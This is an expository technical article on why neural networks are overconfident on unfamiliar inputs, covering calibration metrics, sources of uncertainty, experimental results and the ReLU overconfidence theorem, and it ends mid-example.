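# Overconfidence of Neural Networks on Unfamiliar Inputs, and Carrying Uncertainty Through Deep Models

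## What a network's uncertainty means and where it comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which are set by fitting the function to training examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in images, estimate distances and steer robots. A trained network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even one unlike its training examples, and a classifier also gives each answer a number that looks like a probability. Uncertainty quantification is the field that studies how reliable these numbers are and how to obtain better ones. Much of it concerns overconfidence. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs can assign near-certainty to one of the two when given a photograph of a house number.

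A network's confidence matters because it usually informs a decision. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car whose detection network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction lies ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors for braking, but it can do this only if the network's confidence is low when it should be.

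### From scores to probabilities

A classifier chooses among K classes. Its last layer produces one real number per class, the logit, written $z_k$ for class k. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Logits of 5 for "car", 2 for "van" and 1 for "pedestrian" become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%.

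Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same percentages. The probabilities must also sum to one, so unless the designer added a class for "none of these", softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, therefore describes softmax probabilities as relative confidence rather than true uncertainty.

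The training objective still gives a good reason to read a network's outputs as probabilities. Training normally minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Guo and colleagues note that, in expectation, this loss is lowest only when the network reproduces the true distribution of labels for each input. A network trained on finite data may not reach this minimum, and the argument applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

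Hence the need for a check, and the usual one is calibration. Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers over some distribution of inputs, never of a single answer, and a network can be calibrated on one distribution and badly off on another. Nor is it sufficient. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model which returned the overall class frequencies for every input would be perfectly calibrated and uninformative. (The next section deals with how to measure calibration.)

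Regression networks predict a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front, and in their plain form they give no uncertainty at all. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe the standard remedy: split the end of the network so that it outputs both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the true value $y$ as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The loss for one example is then, up to a constant,

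$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

Suppose the predicted distance is wrong by 2 metres. The loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, about 1.19 with a variance of 4, and about 1.51 with a variance of 16. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. A smaller variance increases the left-hand term too much, and a larger one increases the logarithm too much. The network can therefore learn a variance for each input without uncertainty labels in the training data. Kendall and Gal expect a small variance for a highly textured scene with strong vanishing lines and a large one for a featureless wall.

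The usual measure of uncertainty is variance for regression and often entropy for classification. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that both measures follow from defining uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects, by its own beliefs, from the best action those beliefs recommend. This expected loss is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The difficulty is that nothing in the definition makes the decision-maker's beliefs match reality.

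### Three sources, one camera at dusk

Consider a car driving at dusk, with a forward camera and a network that identifies and locates whatever is on the road.

Input uncertainty comes from noise in the data a network receives. For example, a camera that collects little light gives the network a grainy image of the scene. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza, 2020) models the received image as a Gaussian centred on the "real" one, with a variance that engineers can measure or take from the hardware specification. Input uncertainty is therefore unusual among the uncertainties in a deep network, because engineers may know its size before the network runs.

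Even a flawless image can be ambiguous. A dark upright shape at the kerb may be a pedestrian or a post, and more photographs of the same sort would teach the network how often such shapes are pedestrians, but not what this one is. Depth in a single image is ambiguous in the same way, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and adds that the amount of uncertainty varies across the image.

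Suppose a network is shown a horse-drawn carriage, and none of its training images contained one. Many different settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, but they can give different predictions for the carriage because the training images didn't constrain those predictions. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on pictures of carriages would reduce it. It can arise even when the carriage is in plain view under a street lamp, so that the image is neither noisy nor ambiguous.

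The main practical reason to separate the sources is that their remedies differ. A better sensor helps with grain, and more training data helps with carriages. Neither resolves ambiguity. However, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the common description of it as "irreducible" is too strong. On the car, a second camera or a laser rangefinder might provide those features.

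Papers differ in how they classify the uncertainty that comes from noisy inputs. Loquercio and colleagues call the output uncertainty caused by sensor noise aleatoric. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) treats input uncertainty as conceptually aleatoric but gives it its own term in the total. Keeping it separate seems better for anyone building a system. In the usual regression model, as *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (2021) explains, a single variance has to cover noise in both the input and the output, so an engineer who knows how noisy the camera is at a given time cannot give the model that information. An errors-in-variables model instead treats the recorded image as a noisy reading of a true but unknown input.

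The sources also interact. Loquercio and colleagues argue that a very noisy image should carry more model uncertainty than a clean image of the same scene, even if the scene is common. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues found a related effect on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. When they used a linear approximation to propagate increasing input noise through a network, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose, while the estimate of input uncertainty hardly changed. One toy dataset proves little about cameras, but the result suggests that one kind of uncertainty in the input may appear as another kind in the output.

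Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the information available to the model and on the class of model used. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the example of rolling a fair die. The outcome is pure chance for a model given only the fact that the die was rolled, but with exact measurements of the die's starting position and motion, the outcome is in principle predictable and the aleatoric uncertainty vanishes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about model classes. What a simpler model treats as noise can be learnable structure for a richer model that tracks more hidden variables.

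### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training delivers one setting of the weights and discards the question of which others would have fitted the data as well. The Bayesian approach keeps that question open. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and updates it on the training data $D$ to obtain the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction for an input $x$ is then

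$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The final prediction is an average of the predictions the network would make under every possible setting of its weights. Each prediction counts in proportion to how plausible its setting is, given the prior and the data. The plausible settings should agree about an ordinary saloon car, so averaging changes little. They may disagree about the carriage, in which case the average is less confident than most of the individual predictions.

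Averaging networks' predictions can hide whether the networks disagree. Suppose two equally plausible networks classify the carriage, one giving "car" 99% and "van" 1%, the other the reverse. The average is 50% each. The average is also 50% each for a blurred shape that both networks rate at 50% each, although they agree. A common way to tell the cases apart is to subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference, which measures disagreement, is about 0.92 bits for the carriage (1 minus about 0.08) and zero for the blurred shape (1 minus 1). Much of the literature labels this difference "epistemic" and the average entropy of the individual predictions "aleatoric".

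Researchers disagree about how seriously to take those labels. Kendall and Gal hold that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs far from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues call that implication misleading. They argue that, with finite data, the two entropy terms only estimate the irreducible and reducible parts of a model's uncertainty, and that these estimates can be highly inaccurate. Experimental evidence supports them. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a reassessment of uncertainty quantification for language-model agents, reports that estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and that epistemic estimators predicted the noise in human labelling about as well as aleatoric ones. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, Gillis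 and Trappenberg (2026) treat the decomposition as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. On this evidence, the distinction is useful for asking whether more data would help, but the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately.

For a deep network nobody can compute the integral exactly. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

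The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, by running the network over the training data to get the likelihood and multiplying by the prior. The denominator is the total of that product over all settings, and no formula gives it because the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions. Summing over a grid of weight values is also infeasible, since ten values for each of a million weights would make $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations. Even if the posterior were known, the predictive integral would run over the same space. Every practical method therefore either replaces the posterior with something simpler or samples a few settings of the weights. A later section compares these methods.

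The integral also treats the input $x$ as exact. It averages over possible weights, but not over the scenes that could have produced a grainy image. Accounting for input uncertainty requires a second average, over the possible true inputs.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An image of a car in fog can look unlike anything in the training set, yet "car" is still the right answer. This is an example of covariate shift. If the foggy images are labelled, an engineer can compare the network's accuracy with its stated confidence, just as with clear images. According to Ovadia and colleagues, accuracy will fall as the shift grows, and confidence should ideally fall with it so that the network stays calibrated. For example, if only 60% of the answers in fog are right, the average confidence should also be 60%.

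If the network's only classes are "car", "van" and "pedestrian", no label is right for the carriage. The $Y$ in the definition of calibration then has no value among the network's classes, so calibration is undefined. We can still ask whether the model's output indicates that the input is unfamiliar. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues use measures that don't require a true label, such as the distribution of confidence and entropy. They look for high entropy, meaning probability spread over many classes. This is a rather weak sign of unfamiliarity, because the blurred shape at the kerb also produces a spread of probability, and the spread alone does not distinguish a strange object from an ambiguous one.

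Which case applies depends on the list of labels as much as on the object. If the designer had used the single class "vehicle" instead of "car" and "van", the carriage would have a correct label and would count as covariate shift. Manchingal notes that some authors reserve the term "out of distribution" for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. The broader sense fits the words better, and it makes covariate shift one way of being out of distribution. A claim that a method "handles out-of-distribution data" is hard to interpret without knowing how the method was tested, because good calibration in fog is little evidence of good calibration on new classes such as carriages.

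### Wrong at the source, or lost on the way

In May 2016 an assisted-driving system had its first fatal crash. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) recount in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and that the error passed into motion planning. Two different faults can cause this kind of accident.

The perception network may assign high confidence to a wrong label, in which case later components cannot recover the missing uncertainty. Or it may sensibly assign 60% to "sky" and 40% to "trailer" but pass only the label "sky" to the planner, which then acts as though the probability were 100%. McAllister and colleagues ask for components that accept uncertainty as input and emit it as output, so that it can inform the final decision.

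The same loss can happen inside a single network. The camera's known noise level must be carried through every layer to give an uncertainty about the distance ahead, but an ordinary forward pass carries only the pixel values. Methods that also carry a variance need approximations that distort it. One common cause of distortion is assuming that correlated quantities are independent, which McAllister and colleagues mention as a way approximate Bayesian inference can understate a model's variance.

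Neither repair replaces the other. According to Loquercio and colleagues, methods that carry input noise through a network with fixed weights tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs that are poorly represented in the training data. Methods that sample the weights are also overconfident if they ignore sensor noise. The car at dusk faces both problems, because its image is grainy and contains an unfamiliar object.

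## Measuring overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Whether a network is overconfident depends on the inputs as well as the network, so a test begins with choosing the inputs. For the car at dusk, an engineer worried about fog, a replacement camera with different colours, and objects such as the carriage would need a separate test set for each.

### Building the test

The engineer first has to establish whether the inputs that matter in deployment still have a correct label, because that determines which metrics are available. A car in fog still has a correct label, but the carriage doesn't.

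For fog and similar shifts, the easiest way to make a test set is to degrade an ordinary labelled one with software. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion, including blur, at five intensities each to a single test set, producing 80 degraded copies. For a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, they replaced category values with random ones at varying rates. This approach gives exact control over severity, but blur added by software only imitates a dirty lens. Other researchers have collected new images instead of altering existing ones. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has a companion set called ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet's classes.

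To get inputs that don't belong to any of the network's classes, testers usually take a second dataset and remove the classes that overlap with the training data. Overlapping classes would distort the test, because a network trained to recognize trucks should be confident about a truck from either dataset.

The next steps are to choose a metric and compute it on familiar data as well. An average confidence of 48% on unfamiliar photographs is a large drop for a network that averages 80% on familiar ones, but a small one for a network that averages 50%. The engineer should also report results separately for each severity of shift, because the average can look acceptable even when the network fails in the thickest fog. For example, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a calibration method, plots calibration error from the weakest shift to the strongest. The engineer should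 fix the weights and every tuned setting before looking at the test set.

### The metrics, worked on ten predictions

Suppose the car's network only answers whether there is a pedestrian ahead. An engineer runs it on ten labelled images taken in fog and sorts the answers by confidence.

| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
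| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

The average confidence is 84%, and six of the ten answers are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The engineer groups the n predictions into m bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin $B_i$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

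$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and above | 5 | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| 70% to 90% | 3 | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| Below 70% | 2 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.24. Most of it comes from the top bin, where a planner would trust the network most.

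The ECE depends on the binning. If each of the ten predictions had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.39, because a single answer is either 0% or 100% accurate and so never matches its confidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, for one family of image classifiers, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks had a higher or lower ECE than the less accurate ones. ECE values are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same binning and similar amounts of data.

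Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be computed without bins. It is the training loss from the previous section, $-\log p$ for the correct answer's probability p, averaged over test data. The network's NLL on the ten predictions is 0.89. Answering 50% every time would score a better 0.69, even though the network is right more often than not. One wrong answer, given at 97%, accounts for about two fifths of the total. Ovadia and colleagues list this sensitivity to extreme probabilities as a drawback of NLL. They also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which limits the penalty for any one mistake.

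If the car can decline to answer and slow down instead, its designer needs to know how often it must do so. Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of inputs the network can answer while keeping the error rate among its answers within a limit. The network answers the inputs it is most confident about first. With a limit of 25%, it can answer the top four images, getting one wrong, so coverage is 40%. With a limit of 20%, it can answer only the top two, so coverage is 20%.

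These metrics all require right answers. For images such as the carriage, which have none, the simplest alternative is mean maximum confidence, which is the network's confidence averaged over the unfamiliar set. It can't fall below one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for a network with ten classes.

A second alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well confidence separates two groups. If we draw one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, the AUROC is the probability that the familiar one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. The AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ten predictions contain 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the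 higher confidence in 16 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

Calibration and ranking can change independently, as temperature scaling shows. Guo and colleagues recommended correcting overconfident networks by dividing all the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen on labelled data that the network was not trained on. A temperature of 5 would lower the average confidence of the ten predictions from 84% to 61%, close to their accuracy, and the NLL from 0.89 to 0.64. The AUROC and the coverage would stay the same, because the order of the predictions doesn't change with two classes, though some predictions can swap places with more classes. However, finding this temperature would require labelled images from the fog, and a temperature chosen on clear images might be far too low.

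### What the early experiments found

Three studies from 2018 to 2021 shaped most of the later testing. Their conclusions differ partly because they used different distribution shifts and metrics.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the confidence of image classifiers on images that fit none of their labels. They trained ordinary classifiers on each of four datasets and ran them on other datasets. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 94.9% on familiar test images and misclassified 8.9% of them. Its average confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, 73.8% on pictures of classrooms and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

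For the house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. That 78% is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and it is closer than the AUROC to what an operator would experience.

Hein and colleagues also searched near each noise image for the image that produced the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 100% for all four training sets, although the images still looked like noise. A network's mean maximum confidence on a random sample of inputs can therefore be far below its confidence on nearby inputs.

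Ovadia and colleagues focused on shifts that leave the label valid. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy and calibration got worse for every method they tested. The table gives the ECE of their image classifiers across all the distorted test sets. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of those sets exceeded.

| Training data and method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
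| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, helped in both cases but left large errors on the worst sets. On the advertising data it worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Averaging ten separately trained networks gave lower errors on images than temperature scaling. A later section compares such methods.

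They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of those classes and 60 others, for which every answer counts as wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given at 90% confidence or more were right. On familiar bacteria alone, the networks were right about 80% of the time across all levels of confidence.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested the common assumption that networks become worse calibrated as they become more accurate, a trend that Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The best calibrated were vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, recent designs which do not use convolution (sliding small filters across an image) as earlier networks did. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as images became more distorted. Within most families, larger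 networks were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated under strong distortion.

The reason is less clear, but it does not seem to be more training data. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained one network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect the architecture is responsible, but call for further work before generalising.

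The benchmarks that Minderer and colleagues describe all keep ImageNet's labels, so they include no objects from unknown classes. Minderer and colleagues therefore do not contradict Hein and colleagues.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares the calibration of older and current image classifiers under labelled shifts. The older ones went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the shift grew. The current ones were typically underconfident on familiar images and became either well calibrated or slightly overconfident under shift. Their ECE was substantially lower under real-world shift than on familiar data.

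This improvement may occur even if the networks don't detect the shift. Suppose a network is 85% accurate on familiar images, with an average confidence of 75%. On foggy images, its accuracy and confidence are both 70%. The gap has closed, even though confidence fell by only 5 points while accuracy fell by 15. With the same drops, a network that began with accuracy and confidence both at 85% would end up 10 points overconfident. To distinguish these cases, a report needs to give accuracy and average confidence as well as the ECE.

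Underconfidence can also come from how a model produces its probabilities. CLIP and SigLIP score how well an image matches a caption, and users turn them into classifiers by writing one caption per class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier becomes somewhat overconfident under shift. Minderer and colleagues, however, had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. The findings probably differ because of how the similarities were scaled, since multiplying them by a constant before the softmax raises or lowers every confidence.

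Large pretrained models are also overconfident on unfamiliar inputs in some fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on satellite and other geospatial data and found confident errors under distribution shift. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data did not correct these errors, and averaging several networks helped only partly. Declining to answer at low confidence could not remove them either, because the models were highly confident when they made them. The paper leaves open whether fully retraining the models for the task would change this.

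For images with no right label, the most detailed recent figures come from Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. They propose a training method that lowers confidence on ambiguous synthetic images, and they compare it with plain networks. The table below covers the plain networks only. For five training sets, it gives the average confidence on familiar test images and on the unfamiliar sets with the lowest and highest averages, leaving out images that an attacker had optimised. (A sixth training set, of house numbers, is missing because its published figure for noise simply repeats the one for familiar images, which looks like a copying error.)

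| Trained on | Familiar images | Lowest unfamiliar average | Highest unfamiliar average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 99.5% | 11.0% (noise) | 82.2% (handwritten letters) |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 97.0% | 77.9% (handwritten digits) | 94.3% (textures) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 98.0% | 77.2% (classrooms) | 87.5% (uniform noise) |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 83.0% | 48.3% (house numbers) | 92.2% (noise) |
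| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 79.7% | 35.8% (plants and animals) | 48.3% (places) |

The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 84.2% on images of house numbers, compared with 80.0% in the experiment by Hein and colleagues about seven years earlier. Both teams trained the same general kind of convolutional network in the ordinary way, so the comparison shows that the result is repeatable but doesn't provide evidence about newer designs.

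The ImageNet network looks much better, since its confidence drops by 31 to 44 points on unfamiliar photographs. But a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted between 53% and 72% of the unfamiliar ones, because many familiar images get low confidence too. The network has to choose among 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so it may be no more confident about an ordinary photograph than about an unfamiliar object.

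### Intervals in regression

A network that predicts the distance to the car ahead outputs a mean and a variance, which imply an interval, rather than a confidence in a top class. If its errors are Gaussian and the stated standard deviation is correct, the true distance lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean 95% of the time. To test for overconfidence, the engineer measures how often the true distance falls within that interval. This proportion is usually called coverage too, although it has nothing to do with declining to answer.

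Suppose fog doubles the typical error while the network's predicted standard deviation stays the same. The 95% interval then contains the true distance only 67% of the time. If the error triples, this falls to 49%. In both cases, nothing in the network's output would warn the planner.

*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) proposes metrics for this problem and applies them to a weather-prediction dataset with real shifts. One metric divides the root mean squared error by the square root of the average predicted variance. The ratio is 1 when errors are as large as the network predicts, and 2 in the example of doubled errors. Because the metric gives one number for the whole dataset, it can equal 1 even if the network is overconfident on half the inputs and underconfident on the rest.

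Averages can also hide shifts in coverage. If the intervals contain the true distance 97% of the time in clear weather and 77% of the time in fog, and one drive in ten is foggy, overall coverage is exactly 95%. The engineer would see a perfect result unless the report separated the two conditions. The report should also give the width of the intervals, because a wide enough interval will contain any distance.

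Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the errors on held-out data. It guarantees the stated coverage if the held-out and future examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have arrived in any order. A change from clear weather to fog breaks this condition. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use a conformal threshold to certify that small changes to an image will not alter its label, and they warn that the threshold may be too small under distribution shift. Conformal intervals may be too narrow for the same reason, so an engineer who relies on the guarantee still needs to test it on foggy data.

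### Language models and hard questions

Tests of language models often use very hard questions, but a hard question isn't necessarily unfamiliar. A school exam contains easy and hard questions from the same syllabus. The hard ones have right answers, and a calibrated model would give them lower confidence. An unfamiliar input may be easy for anyone who has seen its kind before, as the carriage would be. The distinction is harder to apply to language models because their training text is so broad that outsiders can rarely tell what it left out.

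Humanity's Last Exam (2025) is a collection of hard, expert-written questions, selected because leading models of the time had failed them. This selection partly explains those models' high calibration errors on the test, since it lowers their accuracy without necessarily lowering their confidence. ImageNet-A has the same problem for image classifiers, because its images were chosen to defeat a particular convolutional network. AbstentionBench (2025), by contrast, includes questions that nobody can answer as posed, for instance because a necessary fact is missing, so any confident answer to them is overconfident.

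Researchers also fit a language model on one set of questions and test it on others, which may differ in difficulty or subject. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* adapts a Llama model to the easy half of a collection of school science questions and tests it on three other sets. One is the difficult half of the same collection, so that shift is mainly in difficulty. *CALIBER* (2026) tests a larger shift. It trains models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems and tests them on general knowledge and science. Calibration improved on two of the three test sets. The paper treats the third, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift that needs separate interpretation, and concludes that calibration outside the training distribution remains difficult.

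Temperature scaling has the same limitation for language models as for images. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling gave the lowest calibration error on most of four models when the test questions matched the data used to choose the temperature. On different questions, it raised the calibration error of a LLaMA model from 0.178 to 0.251.

### Ways a test can mislead

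Testing a network only on unfamiliar inputs that are easy to spot can make overconfidence seem solved when it persists on harder ones. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise images. Its average confidence on noise was 10.0%, the lowest possible value, compared with 82.5% for the first network, and its AUROC was a perfect 1.000. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look similar to those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different classes, its average confidence was 76.1%, compared with 76.4% for the first network.

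Tang and colleagues' method does better, but its results are uneven in the same way. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 84.2% to 13.2%, but on CIFAR-100 photographs only from 86.0% to 64.8%. The error rate on familiar images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. For the car, a test with carriages, trailers and mobility scooters would be more informative than one with house numbers, because the unfamiliar objects the car encounters will be on a road and many will have wheels.

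Tuning can also leak information about the test. Many detectors need examples of unfamiliar inputs to tune their settings. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) address this by running two versions of one such detector. They fit one version on samples from the unfamiliar dataset used for testing, and the other on samples from a different dataset. They treat the first as an upper bound and the second as the realistic case, because nobody can specify in advance what a deployed system will meet. The same caution applies to a confidence threshold or a temperature that someone adjusted after seeing the foggy images.

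Another mistake is to infer good probabilities from a good ranking. If a network gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a planner reading the numbers as probabilities would be badly misled. Conversely, the model in the previous section that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but can't rank its answers.

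A ranking that works on ordinary data may also fail elsewhere. Kalita and Singh compared softmax confidence with a score that takes more compute and measures how stable an answer is under small changes to the image, such as slight rotation or blur. On clean images, softmax confidence was on average the better guide to errors in every family of models they tested. They then attacked the images, changing each pixel by at most 2 steps out of 255. Softmax confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. The stability score had an AUROC of 0.83. Few cars will face such an attack, but the result shows that a score can detect errors well on clean data and still fail on inputs that raise confidence.

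The best calibrated network may not be the best one to use. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks for a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE lower by 0.009. Unless the system declined more than 70% of inputs, the more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every ratio of penalties they tried. This example shows why a report should include accuracy and, where declining is possible, coverage at the risk the application can accept. It doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because the difference in calibration was small.

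### How general the overconfidence is

It is well established that convolutional networks of the kind Ovadia and colleagues tested are overconfident when the inputs shift but the labels remain valid, and their overconfidence grows as the shift becomes more severe. Newer pretrained image classifiers are less overconfident, and sometimes not overconfident at all. The geospatial results are a reason to test that finding in a new field before assuming it holds there.

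For inputs with no correct label, the pattern is less regular. The digit network in Tang and colleagues' table has an average confidence of 11.0% on noise, one point above the minimum possible, so it is not overconfident on those images. On handwritten letters it averages 82.2%, though part of that confidence is reasonable, since a letter O is hard to tell from a zero. The CIFAR-100 network averages 48.3% on house numbers but 92.2% on noise, where it is more confident than on its own test images.

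No simple rule, such as lower confidence for stranger inputs, fits both networks. Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% along almost any direction far enough from the training data, but other researchers have found networks whose outputs drift towards a constant as inputs become more unusual. The next section explains when each happens.

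## Why confidence rises or falls away from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which most convolutional networks apply after each layer. A ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The proof needs only this fact, some geometry and the softmax formula.

### The theorem in outline

A network's hidden units are the intermediate values it computes between input and output. With ReLUs, each hidden unit is either on, so that its value passes through unchanged, or off, so that it contributes nothing. For all inputs that switch on the same set of units, each layer just multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, called biases. Chaining these steps gives a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

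$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of K logits, $V$ is a matrix with one row $v_k$ per class, and $a$ is a vector of K constants. Inputs that activate a different set of units generally have a different $V$ and $a$.

A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own affine function. The regions are convex polytopes (shapes with flat sides), so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. All of this holds for ordinary convolutional networks, because convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear, and max pooling is piecewise linear.

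For a fixed input $x$, the points $tx$ move outward from the origin along a straight ray as $t$ grows. The ray can't leave a region and come back, because the region is convex and would have to contain the whole stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray changes region only finitely often and stays in one region beyond some value of $t$.

In that last region, the logit of class k is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. Let m be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class is

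$$z_m - z_k = t\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x + (a_m - a_k),$$

which grows in proportion to $t$ once the constants no longer matter. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(z_m)$ gives the probability of class m:

$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq m} \exp\bigl(-(z_m - z_k)\bigr)}$$

As the leads grow, every term in the sum goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1.

The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. If class m shared its row with another class, its lead over that class would stay fixed at the difference between two constants, and the confidence would level off below 1. Even with distinct rows, two classes can tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$ in some directions, but a randomly chosen ray has zero probability of following one of them. The theorem therefore covers almost every direction.

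Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition unless its output is constant. A constant output is easy to construct by having every unit of some layer off throughout a region. $V$ is then zero there, and the biases alone determine the output. Later experiments found that real networks can come close to this state.

### A two-class example

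For example, a network might take a single number x as input and have two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first logit is the first unit minus the second, and the second logit is the reverse, so the logits are x and −x. The input space has two regions, the positive and the negative numbers. For positive x, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$.

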